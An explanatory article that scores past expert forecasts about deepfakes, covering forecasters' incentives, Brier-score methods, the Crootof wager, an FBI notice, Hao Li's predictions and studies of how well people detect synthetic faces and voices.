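# How accurate were expert forecasts about deepfakes?

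## What are deepfakes, and what did people forecast about them?

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video, made with machine learning, in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. The name comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos in which software had put the faces of famous women onto other women's bodies. Within months, journalists, academics and politicians were using the username for the whole technology. They were also making predictions that, by December 2026, are old enough to check. Some said fakes would soon look real to anyone, some said detecting them would become almost impossible, and a great many said a fake video could change the result of an election.

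The related term "synthetic media" covers any image, audio or video that machine learning generates or alters, including a portrait of someone who does not exist. A "cheapfake" is misleading media made by ordinary editing, such as slowing, cutting or relabelling real footage. Writers define "deepfake" differently, and a forecast that uses a broader definition can come true in more ways. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), whose article *Deep Fakes* did much to shape the early policy debate, applied the term to all highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, also includes AI-written text.

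### The kinds of synthetic media

On 13 June 2019, the US House intelligence committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which its chairman, Adam Schiff, opened by showing some examples (Schiff, 2019, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*). They covered most of the types of deepfake that existed at the time: a journalist's cloned voice, a "puppet master" video, a face swap that put Senator Elizabeth Warren's face on a comedian's body, and four portraits of people who never existed.

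Face-swap software replaces the face in existing footage and keeps the pose, lighting and background. The 2017 videos used a type of neural network called an autoencoder. One part, the encoder, learns to compress any face into a short code for pose and expression. Two decoders, one for each of the two people being swapped, learn to rebuild that person's face from the code. The user then runs frames of the first person through the encoder and the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

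The puppet-master type, which engineers call reenactment, keeps the target's face but makes it copy another person's movements. Lip-sync software redraws only the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Researchers at the University of Washington did this with Barack Obama, for whom they had plenty of footage. Voice cloning separates what a speaker says from how that speaker sounds. The system learns a numerical summary of the speaker's timbre, rhythm and accent, applies it to new words, and passes the result to a component that produces the sound wave (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*).

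Fully generated images are made without altering existing footage. Early ones were made with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network produces pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Many later systems use diffusion, in which a model learns to remove random noise that has been gradually added to real pictures. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. Video is harder because the face, the light and the background have to stay consistent from frame to frame. Gazis and colleagues point out that once a model can generate such video from a written description, the danger widens from tampering with evidence to inventing whole events.

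Schiff's last example was a cheapfake, a video doctored without AI. A few weeks earlier, someone had altered a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her speech sound slurred. Valley News reported that it had more than three million views. It had drawn more views than any political deepfake in the United States up to then.

### From face swaps to video generators

Timothy Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department, writes that the Reddit forum opened on 2 November 2017. Cole (2017) published the first press report, *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F\*\*ked*, on 11 December, describing a video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created as a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, forum members had built FakeApp, a desktop program that did the technical work for its users. Later that year, the filmmaker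 Jordan Peele helped make a warning video in which Obama seemed to speak Peele's words. In 2019, ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com began to produce faces on demand, and DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) documents how widely deceptive campaigns later used them.

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site and posted a fake video in which President Zelenskyy appeared to order the country's troops to surrender. Video generators also reached the public in the early 2020s. Runway (2025), an American company, describes its Gen-1, which it dates to about December 2023, as the first that anyone could use.

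By 2026 such tools were ordinary consumer products. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents a model that turns any mix of text, pictures, sound and video into new video and lets users create an avatar with their own appearance and voice. Google was still testing how to let people change the speech in existing videos, the function closest to a classic deepfake. In November 2026 Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30-second high-definition clips with sound (罗, 2026, *Sand.ai发布新一代视频生成模型MAGI-2*). Sound had become a standard feature by then, and at least one of the three best-rated models had open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

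Early deepfake programs each did one task for one target, such as swapping a particular face or cloning a particular voice. Newer programs are general-purpose and can often imitate a person from a few examples, or none, without being specially trained to do so. Few of the people making forecasts in 2018 had seen programs like these.

### Four things to forecast

"Deepfakes will get better" can mean several things. Predictions about them concerned four quantities, which speakers often ran together.

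Realism is how convincing a fake looks or sounds. Required inputs are the pictures or recordings of the target, skill, computing power, and money needed to make one. In 2018 a New York Times reporter using FakeApp needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to make a video that Chesney and Citron call semi-realistic. He needed an experienced helper to make a realistic one.

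Detectability is whether people can tell a fake from the real thing, either by eye or with a detector (software that estimates whether media is synthetic). It differs from realism because a video can fool every viewer and still carry statistical traces that software picks up. Detectability also changes as forgers and detector developers adapt to each other. People in the earliest deepfakes hardly blinked because the training pictures mostly showed open eyes, and in early 2018 researchers built a detector based on that flaw. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) describes how forgers could fix it by adding footage of people blinking to the training data.

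Electoral impact, the fourth quantity, is whether fakes disrupt a campaign or change who wins.

Capability forecasts predict what the technology will be able to do, including how realistic deepfakes will be, what inputs they will require and how easily they can be detected. Impact forecasts predict what people will do with the technology and what will follow from it, including electoral impact, fraud, sexual harassment and false evidence in court.

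An impact forecast usually includes a capability forecast and several assumptions about people. For a deepfake to decide an election, somebody has to think it worth making when a simpler trick might work. It has to reach a large audience, many of them have to believe it, the correction has to come too late, and the votes it moves have to exceed the margin. Suppose each of those five steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The deepfake then has about a 17% chance of deciding the election. A forecaster who finds every step plausible can easily think the outcome is more likely than that.

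Chesney and Citron's article correctly predicted that fakes would grow more realistic and that the tools would spread quickly to people without training. They reasoned that making fakes takes knowledge and data rather than a scarce material like plutonium. Their prediction about elections has so far not come true, at least for video. They wrote, in a line Meneses quotes, that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, looked at the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union and found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively altered the result. The exception people most often propose is an audio recording released just before Slovakia's election in September 2023.

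### Who made the forecasts, and what they had at stake

Computer scientists knew the tools best, and several of those who spoke most often in public built detectors for a living. "We are outgunned," Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters in 2019, estimating that 100 people were working on making fake video for every one working on detecting it. The makers of the blink detector wrote in Scientific American that deepfakes were likely to become weapons. Such statements may be accurate, but they are also arguments for funding detection research, and Raza observes that grants, workshops and press attention in the field have focused on the most striking threat rather than the most common one.

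Chesney and Citron, both law professors, follow their forecasts with a survey of criminal penalties, civil liability and regulation, and the case for new law is stronger if the danger is large and near. Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, had less at stake in her forecast. In June 2018 she bet a Manhattan cocktail that by the end of the year a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world and get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. The terms, which Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018) takes from *Wired*, are among the clearest of any deepfake forecast in the record.

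Legislators who warned about deepfakes were also trying to pass bills and put pressure on companies. Senator Ben Sasse, who warned that deepfakes could spur wars, had introduced a bill to make malicious ones a crime. Schiff told social media companies to write their policies at once, "not in 2021 after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". Politicians in that position risk little by raising a false alarm, but it could be ruinous for them to stay silent before a real attack.

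Intelligence and police bodies face much the same lopsided incentives. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators that adversaries were "likely to make use" of new technologies. According to Nextgov's *AI, Deepfakes and the Other Tech Threats That Vex Intel Leaders* (2019), these ranged from deepfakes to cloud computing and the biosciences. Coda Story reports that he also told the hearing that fakes would get harder to handle and that the intelligence community needed restructuring to cope. Europol, the EU's police agency, ran workshops in which more than 80 law enforcement experts considered the trends they expected to affect their work until 2030. Europol's best-known figure, that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026, came from outside the workshops, and its footnote cites a popular book from 2020.

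Consultancies and security firms sell advice about risks, so they have an incentive to find them. In April 2024, Hetzner (2024), *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, featured two political consultants at FGS Global. But a year before the 2020 election, the security firm Nisos wrote that it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including in that election. Meneses calls this a clear minority opinion, though others held similar views. Hwang (2018), in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, bet against a significant appearance in 2020. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* that society would adapt as it had to earlier inventions.

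Prediction platforms are websites where members assign probabilities to questions and build a track record, so they mainly stake their reputation for accuracy. One question on the platform Metaculus was whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a deepfake. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting ability, also put this question to members of the public. The question has a deadline and a checkable event, but it measures something narrower than the worry behind it, since a losing candidate could make the claim even if no deepfake had changed a vote.

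### Warnings without numbers

Outside forecasting platforms and wagers, most predictions were warnings given in hearings, interviews and articles, with no probability attached. Meneses lists eleven examples from before the 2020 election, by senators, scholars, a retired general and others. None gives a probability, and six describe what "could" happen.

The word "could" makes these forecasts hard to score because it fits almost any degree of belief. Someone who says a deepfake could tip the election may put the chance at 2% or at 60%. If no deepfake tips the election, the result counts heavily against a forecast of 60% and hardly at all against one of 2%, but readers can't tell from the wording which was meant. Many warnings also lack a date, so the forecaster can always reply that the event is still coming. Others are conditional. Matt Price of the security firm ZeroFox asked people to imagine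 the impact if a deepfake appeared two or three days before a vote and went viral. If no such deepfake appears, the forecast can't be tested.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Meneses argues that the alarm of 2018 to 2020 helped keep malicious deepfakes out of the 2020 American election by pushing platforms to write rules and states to pass laws. Other explanations are possible. For example, crude edits like the Pelosi video may already have worked well enough. But if Meneses is even partly right, the absence of malicious deepfakes in that election is weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks.

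## How can an old prediction be scored?

To score an old prediction, someone has to turn the original remark into a claim that can be checked against events, and then check it. For predictions about deepfakes, the first step is often harder.

### From a quotation to a verdict

Scoring old predictions starts with a rule for choosing them, such as taking every prediction made in a given set of hearings, or every question a forecasting site filed under one heading. People who rely on memory start with famous predictions, many of which are famous because they failed. Metaculus faced a similar problem when someone calculated a poor accuracy score for its AI forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* traces that score to a small subset of the questions. When Metaculus scored every resolved question in four AI categories (64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with a number or date as the answer),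 its forecasters clearly beat simple baselines. Metaculus was defending its own record, but others can repeat the count because it followed a stated rule.

The rule also has to count a repeated forecast only once, for example if ten officials repeat Europol's figure of 90% synthetic content by 2026.

Next, the scorer records the original wording and its date, and identifies the event, the threshold (how much of it counts), the horizon and the probability. "A deepfake will disrupt the midterms" has an event and a horizon, but it has no probability and doesn't specify how much disruption would meet the threshold.

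The scorer then writes the resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether the prediction came true, before looking up what happened and giving a verdict. A forecast is right if the event happened as described and on time. It is too soon if the event came after the forecast date, and too late if the event came before that date. If the event still hasn't happened, the forecast is not borne out. If the wording is too unclear to tell whether the forecast came true, the forecast is unscorable.

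A forecast's score can depend on how one word is read. According to The Outline, shortly after the first press report on face-swap software, an expert predicted that an easier version could appear within a year or two. A coder on Reddit had one ready in two months. The forecast was right if "within" meant "no later than", but too late if the expert meant that it would take a year or two. The Outline presents it as an underestimate, which is the more natural reading, so it is fairer to score the forecast as too late.

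Finally, a second person should repeat the scoring without seeing the first person's verdicts, because scoring takes judgment even when forecasts look precise. Levermore (2023) checked 32 forecasts from a survey of AI researchers and judged that 10 of the milestones had happened, but gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for that count. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had to decide whether progress in one area had been "impressive", a word he had chosen himself a year earlier. He asked outside specialists to help with the judging.

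### Brier scores and calibration

When a forecast gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was. The score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.04. Lower is better, and on the scale that Metaculus uses, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 90% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, more than three times the score for 50%.

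A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Three Metaculus questions about deepfakes show the arithmetic:

- In Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, 81 forecasters gave a 20% chance that such a video would get two million views in the 2018 campaign. The answer was no, for a score of 0.04.
- In Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 forecasters gave a 75% chance that such an attempt would make a major front page. The answer was yes, for a score of 0.0625.
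- In Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), 187 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a politician would blame such a loss on a deepfake. The answer was no, for a score of 0.0001.

The average of 0.034 is a very good score, but it uses the percentages displayed after each question closed, and by the last weeks of a question forecasters often know most of the answer. For the third question, Metaculus also gives a "baseline score", which compares the forecasts over the question's whole life with a constant 50%. The score was −51.7, and a negative score means the forecasts did worse than a constant 50%. The forecasts must therefore have been far above 1% for a good part of those 19 months. Because forecasts can change this much, a probability should be reported with its date.

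The Brier score, where lower is better, encourages forecasters to state the probabilities they believe. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score in the long run. The first term depends only on the event. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for something with a 5% chance, so a person who forecasts only unlikely disasters, and gives them low odds, will look excellent. Two people's scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions.

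Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. A single forecast can't show it, because an event given a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Ten forecasts at 70% help only a little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 92% chance of seeing between five and nine of the events happen. With a hundred such forecasts, the 95% range is still about 61 to 79. Hardly anyone has made a hundred forecasts about deepfakes, so nobody can measure calibration for most of the people who warned about them.

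A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. If a fifth of the events on a list happen, someone who gave each a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone tell which ones would happen.

### Forecasts that name a year

Forecasts about technology often give a median year, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster's medians are well calibrated, about half the events should happen before their median years and half after. One event that happens early therefore does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, even though that forecast would be scored "too late" by itself.

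Forecasts whose median years are still in the future can bias the count. Suppose a forecaster gave a median arrival year for each of ten events. Four of those years have passed, and two of those four events happened in time. The other six medians are in the future, but two of those events have already happened. Someone who counts every forecast that seems settled will find four early arrivals out of six and conclude that the forecaster expected progress to be too slow. But an event with a median in the future can enter that count only by arriving early. It is sounder to use only the medians that have passed, which gives two out of four, as a calibrated forecaster would get. An event that hasn't happened by its median year counts as late, even though nobody knows yet how late it will be.

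Another method keeps all ten forecasts. It adds up the probabilities they implied for the date of the check and compares the total with the number of events that have happened. Levermore could do this because the researchers in the survey gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. Their forecasts implied that about 9 milestones would be reached by February 2023, and Levermore counted 10. One of the 10 was generating video from a photograph, which had a median forecast of 2026. For his calibration curve, though, Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest stated point, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were. The 32 milestones were also not independent tests, since a single advance in machine learning can bring several of them forward at once.

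### Putting numbers on words

Most warnings about deepfakes were given in words, which have to be converted into numerical probabilities before a Brier score can be calculated. Sherman Kent, who helped build the CIA's system for writing estimates, discussed this problem in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In one example, an intelligence officer briefs others on whether the owners of a foreign airfield will lengthen its runways. If the officer says this is "possible", listeners learn only that it is neither certain nor impossible, whereas "probably" commits the officer to much more. Many deepfake warnings used "could", which is as vague as "possible".

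American intelligence analysts now have a fixed scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives these ranges:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
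| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

By this scale, Dan Coats gave a 55–80% chance that adversaries would use new technologies when he told senators in 2019 that they were "likely" to. The scale doesn't include "could" or "may". Senators, professors and journalists also never agreed to follow it, so applying it to their forecasts would give false precision. For forecasters who used no scale, the best option may be to let other people assign the numbers, which Brundage considered doing for his own older predictions to reduce bias.

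### The two-million-view wager

In June 2018, Rebecca Crootof made a cocktail bet against Tim Hwang, who directed an initiative on AI ethics and governance at Harvard and MIT. The bet has a deadline and a number, which make it easier to score, but press accounts of its terms differ.

Two accounts of the bet differ on which video would count. In IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*, the video had to be about "a political candidate", and the headline places the scandal in the US midterms. In the *Wired* account quoted by Political Wire, it had to "roil" an electoral campaign, which could be anywhere in the world. Both give the same conditions for views and debunking.

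A fake of a candidate that three million people watched but did not care about would satisfy the first version of the prediction but not the second. A fake of a foreign president that disrupted another person's campaign would satisfy only the second.

No reported deepfake met either version by the end of 2018. Hwang wrote on 13 December, in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018), that the technology had not appeared in the midterms. He had bet a drink on it, but Metaculus also resolved its question about national American candidates as "no". For the rest of the world, the best evidence is a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a deepfake-detection company that had good reason to publicise any use of deepfakes in a disinformation campaign. The report found no known case, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*.

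Some videos that came close to meeting the bet's conditions show what each condition rules out. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports that the Obama video Jordan Peele helped make drew about five million views on Facebook and more than five million on YouTube. It came out in April 2018, two months before the bet. Without the condition about debunking, it would have passed the required view count before Crootof and Hwang made the bet. But its makers openly presented it as a fake, and Obama wasn't running for office.

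In October 2018 João Doria, a candidate for governor of São Paulo, said that compromising videos of him were false and asked for legal action, according to Congresso em Foco's *Doria diz que vídeos de orgia são falsos e pede medidas judiciais* (2018). A candidate's denial doesn't prove that a video was made with machine learning or show how many people saw it before the denial, so a scorer can't settle the bet with a denial alone.

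The oddest case came on 31 December 2018, the last day of the wager, when Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, who had been ill, gave a New Year's address. He moved so stiffly that a political rival and many others called the video a deepfake. Soldiers then attempted a coup. The video had a larger political effect than anything Crootof had described. But MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* explains that forensic analysis has not shown it to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

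Crootof's forecast missed its deadline, but whether it was too soon or not borne out depends on the threshold. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) reports that a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had received more than two million views. If any deceptive deepfake of a politician counts, the forecast was too soon. A strict reading requires a deepfake that disrupted a campaign and had two million views before any debunking. The Carney video doesn't meet that standard, because it imitated a government announcement about transport regulations and DFRLab's figure doesn't show how many of the views came before the first debunking. On the strict reading, the forecast is "not borne out" until a case meets both conditions.

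The bet also gives a rough probability. Someone who stakes one drink against another should think the event at least 50% likely, which implies a Brier score of 0.25 or worse for Crootof. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.04 on its narrower question. Crootof's implied score shouldn't count for much, since people bet cocktails partly for fun.

### The FBI's "almost certainly"

On 10 March 2021, the FBI's Cyber Division sent private companies a notice about synthetic media. *FBI Warns That Deepfakes Will Be Used Increasingly in Foreign Influence Operations* (Sewell, 2021) quotes the notice's main forecast, which was that malicious actors would "almost certainly" use "synthetic content" in cyber operations and foreign influence campaigns within 12 to 18 months. The forecast period therefore ended in September 2022 at the latest.

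On the intelligence scale, "almost certainly" means 95–99%. The FBI didn't give a number, and ODNI exempts purely law enforcement information from its directive, so this range is only a reasonable translation of the FBI's wording. At 97%, the midpoint, the forecast scores 0.0009 if it came true and 0.94 if it didn't.

On a lax reading, any malicious use of synthetic media in such operations counts, and there were many cases. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, report that more than two-thirds of the deceptive networks Meta disrupted that year had accounts whose profile pictures a GAN had probably made. These faces aren't deepfakes, since they don't depict real people, but they fit the FBI's term, "synthetic content". The FBI's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* warned in June 2022 of growing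 complaints about fake applicants for remote jobs. That evidence is weaker, because the complaints described "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes", and the FBI was reporting on the outcome of its own forecast.

The fake Zelenskyy surrender video is a better case because it showed a real person and hackers released it a year after the notice. One such incident makes the forecast right as worded.

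A strict reading would require state-backed groups to make significant use of sophisticated deepfakes. By that standard, the FBI was wrong about the date. In September 2023, a year after the window closed, *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, by the NSA, FBI and CISA, reported "limited evidence" that state-sponsored actors were using sophisticated deepfakes, apart from fake profiles on social networks and deceptive texts and calls. Free tools that needed little or no technical skill were already widely available.

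The lax reading is fairer because the FBI's sentence has no condition about states, sophistication or scale, and on that reading the forecast was right. But it was very easy to get right, because it predicted that something already happening would continue. According to Sewell, the FBI alleged in the same notice that Russian and Chinese actors were already using generated profile pictures, and Nimmo and Agranovich date the rapid rise of such pictures to 2019. The FBI gave its forecast a probability of at least 95%, but anyone who assumed that next year would be like last year would have scored just as well.

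The forecast also covered only whether the technology would be used, not how effective it would be. Nimmo and Agranovich write that the generated faces didn't help networks evade Meta's enforcement, which targets suspicious behaviour rather than suspicious pictures.

### Hindsight, "perfect" fakes and three different dates

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it also affects how people read old forecasts. A vague warning from 2018 can look prophetic to someone who has seen the video generators of 2026, or hysterical to someone thinking of the elections that passed without a decisive deepfake.

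Writing the criteria before checking the outcome is supposed to keep hindsight from shaping them, but anyone scoring deepfake forecasts in 2026 already knows roughly what happened. The scorer can partly correct for this by taking thresholds from what the forecaster said at the time, or by asking someone who doesn't know the outcome to write them. If strict and lax readings lead to different verdicts, the scorer should publish both.

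Vaguely worded forecasts are the easiest to reinterpret once the outcome is known. A well-known example is the computer scientist Hao Li's 2019 forecast of "perfectly real" fakes. "Perfectly" could mean that people scrolling on their phones don't notice anything wrong, that volunteers in an experiment do no better than guessing, that forensic specialists can't find a flaw, or that detectors can't either. Those events can happen years apart. The terms "successful" and "real damage" in the Metaculus question about 2023 are almost as vague. That question closed on 31 December 2023, and Metaculus resolved it the following March.

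Forecasters and scorers also confuse three dates: when something works in a laboratory, when the public can get it, and when people use it for the purpose in question. The gaps between these dates vary widely. Face-swap software went from a difficult program to an easy app in two months. By June 2018, when the bet began, "Deep Video Portraits", a paper by a team that included Stanford researchers, had shown some of the most realistic video puppetry yet, but political campaigns still weren't using such videos. "Why haven't we seen it yet?" Hwang asked in *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal*.

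A forecast's wording determines which date to score it against. In the survey that Levermore scored, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore could check only whether someone had publicly done it, so he may have undercounted feasible tasks. With deepfakes, the more common mistake is to overcount, by citing a striking laboratory demonstration as proof that a forecast about elections came true.

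## When did fake faces and video become convincing?

The best-known forecast about how realistic deepfakes would become came from Hao Li, then an associate professor of computer science at the University of Southern California. Li both studied and made fakes. His team helped put the actor Paul Walker into *Furious 7* after Walker's death, and his startup, Pinscreen, worked on digital avatars. In September 2019, he made two forecasts, two days apart, that gave very different dates for perfect deepfakes.

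### Li's two dates

On 18 September, Li told an MIT Technology Review conference that deepfakes would be "perfect" in two to three years, or between September 2021 and September 2022. "There will be no way to tell if it's real or not," he said, according to the magazine's *The world's top deepfake artist*.

Two days later, he told CNBC that "perfectly real" videos would be accessible to everyday people in six to 12 months, as Business Insider reported. USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019), a notice from Li's institute, dates the interview to 20 September, so the new window ran from March to September 2020.

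When CNBC asked what had changed, Li said recent developments, including the app Zao, had led him to "recalibrate". Zao let people put themselves into film and television scenes using one photograph, and it became the most downloaded app in China's iOS store within a weekend. But it launched on 30 August, according to WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), and Li had already talked about it at the conference, so it can't explain why he changed his forecast between the Wednesday and the Friday.

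The two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Specialists should be able to make perfect deepfakes before everyone else can, but Li gave the earlier date for deepfakes that anyone could make. He may have meant something less demanding by "perfectly real" on television. If so, he returned to a stricter standard on 2 October, when he told WBUR that the technology could be perfect in as little as six to 12 months, and that even "the best possible algorithm" would not be able to tell the result from a real video.

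Li reasoned that researchers mostly knew how to do it already. He told CNBC by email that the remaining work was to train with more data and put the method into practice. On air, he had said that most deepfakes were still very easy to spot with the naked eye, though some were "really, really convincing".

### Other forecasts of realism

Li had recently made the opposite mistake. He told the conference that "a few months ago" he had said it might be years before anyone could easily make a deepfake, and that Zao came out a week later. (These dates conflict, because a week before Zao's launch was less than a month before the conference.) He was wrong about ease of use, since Zao needed only a phone and a photograph. But the quality was still limited, and MIT Technology Review called the app "far from" perfect.

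Other forecasts were also too late. For example, one expert expected an easier face-swap program to take a year or two, and AI researchers gave a median date of 2026 for generating video from a photograph.

Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer* erred in the other direction. It accepted Li's second forecast without question and predicted that everyday internet users would have perfect deepfake technology before the US presidential election of November 2020. "Perfect" meant virtually impossible to detect with the naked eye. Almost four years after that election, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) was still testing the concern that such fakes would "soon" be indistinguishable from real video.

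Chesney and Citron correctly predicted in 2019 that deepfakes would become more realistic, but they gave no date, so their forecast was less risky. Sceptics of the time, such as Tim Hwang and the security firm Nisos, mostly doubted that people would use deepfakes to much effect, a view that did not depend on whether the fakes looked real.

In this small group, people who forecast when a tool would exist or become easy to use overestimated how long it would take, and people who forecast perfect fakes underestimated it. A plausible reason is that a tool exists as soon as one programmer releases it, but a perfect fake must have no noticeable flaws, and the last flaws may be the hardest to remove.

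### How experiments test realism

The best evidence of whether fakes are convincing comes from experiments in which researchers show people a mixture of real and synthetic items, usually half of each, and ask them to label every one. The share of fakes that people spot can mislead by itself, because someone who calls everything real spots no fakes but recognises every real item. A fairer measure is the average of the share of fakes spotted and the share of real items recognised. People who can't tell the difference score about 50% on this measure, whichever answer they favour.

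*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies, which concluded that people detect deepfakes inconsistently and often too poorly to be relied on. This supports the general worry about deepfakes, but a pooled result can't show when each medium became convincing, because the tools changed so much from one study to the next.

Experiments may also overstate or understate how well people spot fakes in ordinary life. Participants know that some items are fake, and Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, point out that people who have no reason for suspicion may do much worse. But researchers usually pick the best fakes they can make, while people online also come across bad ones.

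### Still faces

By 2022, people without training could do no better than guess whether a portrait showed a real person. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports that in experiments Nightingale and Farid published that year, 315 untrained people labelled 48.2% of faces correctly. In a second experiment, 219 people labelled 59% correctly after studying typical flaws in AI-generated images.

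In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got almost the same result with far more people. They asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. The students got 49% right. They recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the fakes, so they were calling most faces real whether or not they were.

A convincing fake picture of a known person is harder to make than one of an invented stranger, because viewers can compare it with their memory of the face. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found that AI images now fool viewers who know the face, too.

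Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot. Ivory and colleagues showed 172 people faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for less than three seconds each, and the participants got 65.5% right. Those who said they looked at skin smoothness did better. But the participants had first seen labelled examples and practised with feedback. Training also helped in 2022, so it may account for part of the difference.

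Synthetic pictures that show more than a face contain more clues that they are fake. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study in which 50,444 people made almost 750,000 judgments and spotted 76% of synthetic photographs. The pictures included full figures and groups as well as portraits.

### Voices

Listeners used to be fairly good at detecting cloned voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) lists three earlier studies with accuracies of 70%, 73% and 80%, but none of those studies used the best commercial software. For their experiments, Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, the service used to make a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice in January 2024.

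In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. But when the recordings came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" only 11% of the time. Another 300 listeners judged whether single recordings were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did better with longer clips.

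Voice clones did even better in experiments from October 2024, reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each and played the clones and real voices to 50 listeners, who called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. The difference was not statistically significant. Fakes are "hyperrealistic" when people call them human more often than the real thing. Some researchers have found this for faces, but Lavan and colleagues did not find it for voices.

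Another 50 listeners heard the same recordings of real people alongside generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone. They called only 41% of the generic voices human, compared with 81% of the real ones. Across the two experiments, listeners evidently doubted real voices more when the fakes alongside them were good.

Ivory and colleagues used recordings from the same set of real voices and clones. Their 172 participants scored only 54.0% on voices, compared with 65.5% on faces, and their confidence was a poor predictor of whether they were right. Bhatti and colleagues report 37.5% for recordings of scam calls, but that result deserves little weight because the study had 22 listeners and only two human speakers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that unaided listeners are unreliable.

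### Face-swapped video

Face swaps vary more in quality, so an average detection rate is less informative. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Korshunov and Marcel in which viewers spotted 71% of the easy deepfake videos but only 25% of the very difficult ones. The best face swaps were therefore fooling most viewers within about a year of Li's forecasts.

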